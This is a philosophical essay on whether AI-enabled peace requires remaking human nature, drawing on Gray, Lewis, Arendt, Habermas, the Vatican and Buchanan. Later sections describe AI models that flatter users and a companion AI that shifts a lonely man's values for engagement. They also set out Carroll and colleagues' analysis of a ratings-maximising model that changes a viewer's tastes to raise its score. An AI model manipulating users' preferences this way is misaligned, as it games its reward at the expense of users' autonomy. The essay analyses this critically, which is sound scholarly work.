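Critics suspect that even gentle promises about AI assume that people can be remade according to a plan, as a ruler would assume if he ordered everyone to take a drug for kindness. They argue that anyone who promises a world without conflict must imagine humanity as a single agent that can examine its own nature, decide what is wrong with it and correct it.

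The charge contains two claims. The first is that nobody can change human nature as they choose, and the second is that humanity is not an agent that could decide to change it. Either could be true without the other. A dictator with an effective enough drug could change human nature without humanity having decided anything, and two hundred governments could act together by signing a treaty without changing anyone's nature.

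### Gray's objection

In *Straw Dogs* (2002), Gray attacks the belief that humans are radically different from other animals. He points out that nobody expects whales or gorillas to take charge of their destiny as a species, and he sees no reason to expect it of people. Stafforini's collection of quotations includes Gray's line "'Humanity' does not exist. There are only humans". Humans have conflicting needs, and no procedure turns several billion of them into one agent with one purpose.

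Gray adds that science gives people more power without making them wiser. Anyone who used it to improve human beings would build their own ordinary human faults into the result. "Any new-model humanity will only reproduce the familiar deformities of its designers," he writes, in a passage in the online collection *John Gray (philosopher)*. Another passage, in Farnam Street's *John Gray*, calls the frailty of human nature an insoluble problem, and the only one that technical progress leaves unsolved.

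In *Black Mass* (2007), Gray explains where he thinks the opposite belief came from. In Macmillan's online excerpt, he argues that the first Christians expected God to end war, hunger and oppression after one last battle. In his view, the French Jacobins and the Russian Bolsheviks hated traditional religion but kept its expectation of a sudden break in history, and thought they could bring it about themselves. According to the South China Morning Post's *Future imperfect*, Gray holds that people who believe they can create paradise by force will find mass bloodshed easy to justify. According to The Hedgehog Review (2008), the book's deepest target is the idea that humanity can be redeemed at all.

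Hassabis's forecast that humanity will live in a non-zero-sum world for the first time sounds like the break in history in the Book of Revelation, but that resemblance doesn't make it wrong, and whether fusion will be cheap is a question for engineers. Gray offered a better test in an interview with Ash in *Critiques of Utopia and Apocalypse*. He would call a project utopian if people can know beforehand, with reasonable confidence, that it cannot succeed. By that test, a programme of cheap desalination is not utopian, but a world in which nobody has any reason to fight almost certainly is.

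Gray is less hostile to improvement than his reputation suggests. He told Ash that a civilised state controls violence and that societies should drop repression that serves no purpose, such as hostility to sexuality. In a passage of *Straw Dogs* quoted by the blog How to Save the World, he describes political programmes as "modest devices for coping with recurring evils". An arms treaty or a ceasefire fits that description.

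Gray also accepts that people change. In his 2026 review, he writes that electricity and the internet altered "human beings themselves in ways nobody could envision". *Straw Dogs* goes further and calls moral intuitions shallow and transient, because everyone is now as sure that inequality is wrong as everyone was a century ago that gay sex was wrong. So he must be objecting only to planned change.

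Even there, Gray leaves an exception. *Straw Dogs* predicts that if cloning people becomes possible, somebody will breed soldiers who lack normal human emotions. That would be a deliberate and successful remaking of people, so Gray is really denying only that anyone will remake people for the good of all. This is easier to defend than the claim that human nature cannot change. It also fits the history of attempts to shape people's values fairly well, since governments taught some children to hate a minority, but the Soviet "new man" never appeared.

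Gray (2023) also claims, in *The human era is ending*, that there is no "we" to steer technology, meaning no species-wide agent that could guide AI. That is true, but it shows less than he thinks, because many separate parties can restrain a technology without becoming a single agent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. AI is a harder case, because those chemicals were made by few companies, which soon had substitutes to sell. Still, Gray himself allows that some societies might manage to use AI mainly for purposes they think good.

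The critic Danny Postel, in The Nation's *Gray's Anatomy*, accuses Gray of recommending "complete political passivity". He also asks how someone who thinks people cannot shape their destiny can propose, as Gray does in his next book, that regimes find new ways to coexist. Hudson, posting extracts from *Straw Dogs* to a mailing list, complained that Gray says we control "very little" of what we most care about when consistency required him to say "nothing". Gray's wording suggests an answer to Postel, since a little control may be enough for regimes to agree on a treaty.

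Postel prefers the philosopher Richard Rorty, who wrote that people who work together can make themselves into whatever they are clever and brave enough to imagine. Rorty's claim exaggerates at least as much in the other direction, since the Bolsheviks imagined a new kind of person and failed to create one.

### Lewis on who would do the choosing

The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis made a different objection in *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures from 1943 (e-book, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He assumed for the sake of argument that remaking people would work, and asked who would then have power over whom.

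Lewis begins with aeroplanes, radio and contraception. Buying a plane ticket does not make a passenger powerful, since the airline can refuse to carry him and an enemy can use the same invention to bomb him. Radio makes its listeners targets for propaganda. Contraception lets people who are alive decide whether others will ever exist. Lewis concludes that what we call man's power over nature is power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument.

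The same holds between generations. If one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker than their ancestors, however good their machines, because someone would already have decided how they would want to use them. Even within that age, only a small minority would make the choices. Lewis imagined "a few hundreds of men" ruling billions upon billions. He did not think public ownership would solve this, because in practice it means a government's power over its people.

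The number no longer seems fanciful, because a small group of employees at a few companies decides how AI models used by hundreds of millions of people will answer moral questions. These employees have nothing like the control Lewis described. Users argue with the models, ignore them or switch to others, and the attitudes that AI changed in experiments mostly drifted back within months. But Lewis's argument depends only on how few people choose and how well their choices work, and AI could make those choices work better.

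Lewis also argued that the people in charge, whom he called the Conditioners, would have no standard left to choose by. He used the Chinese word Tao for the moral principles he found in many traditions, such as duties to parents, children and the weak. He compared past teachers, who were bound by the principles they passed on, to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". In his view, the Conditioners would instead regard conscience as a product they could manufacture in a dozen versions.

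Suppose they have to decide whether future people should feel any duty to their descendants. Their own sense of duty to posterity cannot settle this, because they know how upbringing produced it and are deciding whether to keep producing it. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," Lewis writes. The same is true of every other value they hold. In the end they can only do what they happen to want, and what they want will depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. Their attempt to conquer nature would leave everyone subject to their natural impulses.

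This second argument works only against planners who step outside all their values at once, which hardly anyone would do. Someone who wants people to be less selfish already values generosity, one of the ancient duties Lewis lists, so she is judging one part of human psychology by another. Lewis accepts moral reform that comes from within in this way. He contrasts a theorist who would redesign English spelling for commercial convenience with a poet who changes the language because she knows and loves it, and says the legitimate reformer works like the poet. Such a reformer shows that a rule conflicts with something its own defenders consider more basic, as many abolitionists did when they asked Christian slaveholders whether they treated others as they would wish to be treated.

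His first argument survives, because a planner with excellent values would still be a few people deciding for billions.

*The sinister return of eugenics* (Gray, 2022) shows how such planners have chosen in the past. The Liberal reformer William Beveridge, who later designed Britain's welfare state, wrote in 1906 that people too defective to be employed should lose the vote, their freedom and the right to have children. Bertrand Russell defended compulsory sterilisation for people he called mentally defective. Sweden legalised eugenic sterilisation in the 1930s and did not require consent until 1976, and American authorities forcibly sterilised more than 70,000 people during the twentieth century. Many respectable progressives supported these policies, and most supporters believed they were improving humanity.

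Gray thinks the biologist Julian Huxley connects that movement with the present. Huxley gave up racial theory in the 1930s but not eugenics, and in 1951 he introduced the word "transhumanism" for humanity's attempt to overcome its limitations. According to Gray, Huxley never doubted that better humans would have brains like his own. Gray contrasts this view with the example of Charles de Gaulle's daughter Anne, who had Down's syndrome and whom her famously cold father called "my joy". Someone who ranked people by their capacity to give and receive love would design a different species from the one Huxley wanted.

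Gray concedes that transhumanists usually want people to enhance themselves voluntarily, which removes the worst feature of eugenics. He fears the outcome would be a few rich, clever, long-lived people and a mass of disposable others. If he is right, voluntary enhancement would create a new positional good and a new reason for conflict.

### Arendt, Habermas and the Vatican

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian regimes had already tried to alter human nature. She thought this was the ultimate aim of their ideologies, more than conquest or a new economic order, and that the concentration camps were the laboratories for it. The regime first took away the victims' legal rights. It then made conscience useless, as when Nazis told a Greek mother to choose which of her three children they would kill. Finally,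 it destroyed each prisoner's individuality, until people only reacted and no longer began anything of their own.

The philosopher Eric Voegelin objected in 1953 that a nature, by definition, cannot change. Arendt replied that this was little comfort if a regime could eliminate freedom from human life anyway. Her reply seems stronger, because the definition made no difference to what the prisoners suffered. But the camps showed only that people with enough power can destroy human capacities, not that anyone can add better ones.

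Gray says that a single humanity does not exist. Arendt's account makes this complaint more troubling, because she thought that total domination tries to create one by organising people as if they were all one individual. She thought it needs terror to do this because people differ.

Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its mediator, objected even to well-meaning parents choosing genes to enhance their children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that a teenager whose parents raised her to be a musician can argue with them and eventually reject what they taught her. If they had selected her genes for music, she could not argue with that choice, and their intention would remain fixed in her genes. Habermas feared that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of the people who designed her. He accepted genetic treatment for serious disease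 because anyone can presume that the child would have agreed.

The contrast between genes and upbringing is less sharp than he needs it to be. People can't undo their first language or their first five years either, and an inborn gift for music doesn't force anyone to practise. His test is still useful for AI. An AI tutor that a child talks to every day from the age of three looks like upbringing, because she can argue with it. But if she and her friends all learned to argue from it, she may struggle to think of objections.

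The Catholic Church set out its position in *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. The note treats AI as a product of human intelligence that ought to serve people, and holds that a person's worth comes from God and does not depend on ability or achievement. It warns against seeking from AI the fulfilment people can find only in God, and calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. Leo XIV, elected pope that May, told the cardinals within days that AI's challenge to human dignity, justice and labour was one of his reasons for choosing his name.

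Gray and the Vatican both reject the idea that technology can save humanity, but for nearly opposite reasons. Gray thinks people cannot be redeemed and do not need to be, while the Church thinks they badly need redemption but cannot achieve it themselves. The Church objects to treating people as defective products, an objection that someone who does not believe in God can share. It can hardly object to the aim of making people less selfish, since it has asked that of them for two thousand years.

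### In defence of changing human nature

The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that there is a fixed human nature to protect. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) he points out that evolution has never stopped changing people. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, spread in Europe and parts of Africa and Asia after herding made it useful. Evolution favours whatever helps genes to spread, including some cruelty, so a trait is not good just because it is natural. Buchanan also regards literacy and science as enhancements, since they greatly extended what human minds could do, and few people want to give them up.

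This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human nature ought to stay as it is, but it hardly answers Gray. He agrees that human nature keeps changing and doubts only that anybody can steer it, and the change that let adults digest milk was indeed unplanned.

Buchanan's second argument does answer Gray. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), he and Russell Powell argue that people's concern for strangers is flexible, and tends to grow where life is safe and shrink where people face disease, scarcity or hostile groups. If so, peace would require the right conditions rather than a new human nature, because the existing one already includes the kinder response. Malik's *blank slates and straw dogs* (2013) describes a related view held by the psychologist Steven Pinker, that the mind has many parts and an innate desire is only one of them. On this view, a man may naturally want revenge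 but not seek it because he wants a quiet life more.

This makes progress possible without remaking anyone, but also fragile. If kindness to strangers depends on safety, a pandemic or a depression could undo it. Gray has said much the same. The Independent's review of his later book *The Immortalization Commission* sums up his view that moral knowledge "can be lost as easily as it is gained".

A second reply is that societies already shape values. Primary schools deliberately teach children to share and to wait their turn, and few people call this tyranny. A defender might ask why it would be worse for an AI tutor to do the same thing better. Lewis argued that education's limited power had always been a safeguard. Plato wanted the state to raise infants in a bureau, and Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children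 were too obstinate to follow such schemes. Children also have many teachers, who contradict each other. But if half the world's children learned from one company's model, a mistake in the model's standard of good character would reach all of them at once.

The third reply is that values will change whether or not anybody plans it, so refusing to choose leaves the result to accident or commerce. This is probably the strongest reply in practice. Companies want users to come back, and Cheng and colleagues found that users prefer AI models that flatter them, so companies could make the public vainer without intending to.

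That is a good reason to pay attention, but it does not justify choosing everyone's values. Governments took lead out of petrol because it damages children's brains, and they did not need a theory of the ideal child to do so. Similarly, a regulator could stop companies from training models to flatter people while leaving users to decide what to care about. Someone must still judge which influences are harmful, and people will disagree about borderline cases, but they would have much less to disagree about than if they were deciding what human character should be.

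### When a change of values is legitimate

Few people object to every change of values, so the difficulty is saying which changes are legitimate. Being glad of a change afterwards may not be enough to make it legitimate. Suppose a lonely man talks every night to an AI companion whose maker earns more the longer he stays. Over a year, it praises him whenever he puts himself first and goes quiet when he mentions his sisters. He comes to value independence above family and stops returning his sisters' calls. When asked about it, he says he has finally grown up, and he is sincerely grateful.

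His gratitude is little evidence that the change was good, because he is judging it by the values it gave him. He might have resented a clumsier manipulation, so judging by gratitude favors the most thorough manipulators. But a different man might say the same words after leaving a family that really had mistreated him.

Asking for approval beforehand fails too. John Newton captained a slave ship in the early 1750s and saw nothing wrong with the trade, but in 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it. As a young man he would probably not have agreed to this change in his values, even though it was a good one.

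The philosopher Agnes Callard explains in *Aspiration* (2018) how people can change their own values rationally. Her examples include a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student cannot yet give her full reason for taking it, because only someone who already loves the music could. But she knows her grasp of that reason is partial and expects the class to improve it. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The student does much of the work herself, and can give up if she finds that the music is not what she hoped for.

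An AI model could help such a student a great deal by choosing the next piece or pointing out what to listen for. A pill that made her love Beethoven overnight would produce the same taste without her understanding why it was worth acquiring. However, Callard's account does not cover every legitimate change, since parents come to love a baby without having worked at it. Working at a change also does not guarantee a good result, because a recruit to a violent movement may work just as hard at becoming ruthless.

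A more useful test is how the change came about. Did the person know somebody was trying to change her? Could she hear the case against the change from someone else, and could she stop or turn back? Would whoever influenced her have gone on if it had made her life worse? The lonely man's companion does badly on all of these, and the music class does well. A public campaign against drink-driving would also do well if its opponents were free to criticise it. The God Machine fails on the first question because it would alter people's plans without their noticing.

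The answers to these questions are a matter of degree, and children cannot meet the standard, because a five-year-old has not agreed to go to school. For children, the nearest substitute for agreement is probably a variety of influences and a real chance, when they are older, to reject what they were taught.

### AI that can change the preferences it serves

Developers usually say that AI should help people get what they want, but this goal becomes ambiguous when the AI can also affect what people want. Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

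Suppose a model chooses what a man watches on each of 100 evenings. He would now rate a nature film at 6 and a political shouting match at 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that watching one shouting match would permanently change his taste, so that he would rate shouting matches at 9 and nature films at 2.

If the model shows him films on all 100 evenings, his ratings add up to 600. If it shows him shouting instead, he rates the first evening 1 and each of the other 99 evenings 9, for a total of 892. A model trained to maximise his ratings will therefore change him, although nobody told it to and his present self would give the 100 evenings of shouting a total of only 100.

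If we replace the films with pop songs and the shouting with Beethoven, every number can stay the same, but most people would call the result an education. We can't tell from the ratings alone which change is legitimate.

A rule that always followed the man's present taste would protect him from the shouting but also keep him from Beethoven. A rule that followed his later taste would permit any manipulation that succeeded in changing it. A rule that required both his earlier and later selves to approve would prevent both changes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules of this kind and found that each either allowed influence people might not want or made the AI too cautious. They suspect there may be no straightforward solution.

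The alignment researcher Nora Ammann called this the "value change problem" in a series of essays in 2023. She argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, and she judges a change's legitimacy by the process that produced it. Prevention is easy to overlook because it can feel like good service. A model that catered perfectly to the tastes a man had at twenty might help keep them from changing for the rest of his life.

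### Which routes need people to be remade

The charge of remaking applies very unevenly to the ways in which AI might reduce conflict or change values.

| Route | Does it need people to be remade? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | No | People can stop fighting over water while remaining as selfish as before. Children raised in plenty may want different things, but nobody has to plan that. |
| Better bargaining | No | It finds terms that suit what the parties already want, and makes promises easier to check. |
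| Imposed order | Not at first | The strongest power only has to make fighting hopeless. It would turn to remaking if it tried to train people never to want to resist. |
| Mediation | No | The parties can refuse any text, and can accept one without changing their values. |
| Moral convergence | Not in theory | People are supposed to agree through their own reflection. Making actual people adopt the conclusions of their idealised selves would be remaking. |
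| Persuasion | Only if it aims at values in general | Correcting a false belief leaves values alone. A campaign to make a whole population less selfish would not. |
| Everyday use | No, unless developers intend it | Habits and values may drift without any plan. Designing models to give users a chosen character would be remaking. |
| Moral enhancement | Yes, as a programme for everyone | It aims to change people's motives directly. One adult who takes a drug to control his temper is changing only himself. |

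Gray's objection therefore applies most strongly to moral enhancement and applies little to abundance, bargaining and mediation, which assume that people will stay much as they are. Those three can fail for other reasons, such as when a rival breaks a promise or groups refuse to share a shrine.

Claims about imposed order and moral convergence don't initially treat humanity as something that can be remade, but they could easily come to do so. A government that keeps the peace with guards must always pay for them, so it has a lasting reason to prefer subjects who don't need guarding. Someone who is sure what people would want after perfect reflection may lose patience with what they say they want now. In both cases, it matters whether people can still say no.

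Everyday use is the most awkward row because it may change more people than any deliberate programme, yet nobody has to intend the result. Gray's argument does not rule this out, since he expects technology to change people in ways they did not choose and thinks they will have to live with it. Lewis's argument applies only partly, because the companies have power over their users but may not know what they are doing with it.

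When Stephen Cave writes that we must decide how AGI should transform society, Gray would ask who "we" are. Most of the routes don't require anyone to speak for the whole species. A desalination plant needs an owner and customers, and a treaty needs signatories. Gray's question becomes serious when someone has to decide what everyone will care about.

If Hassabis expects plenty to make people less selfish, he is predicting how people will respond to new circumstances, and Gray's objection to planned change does not apply. But if he expects companies to build models that make their users less selfish, he would have to say who decides how selfish people ought to be and how users could refuse.
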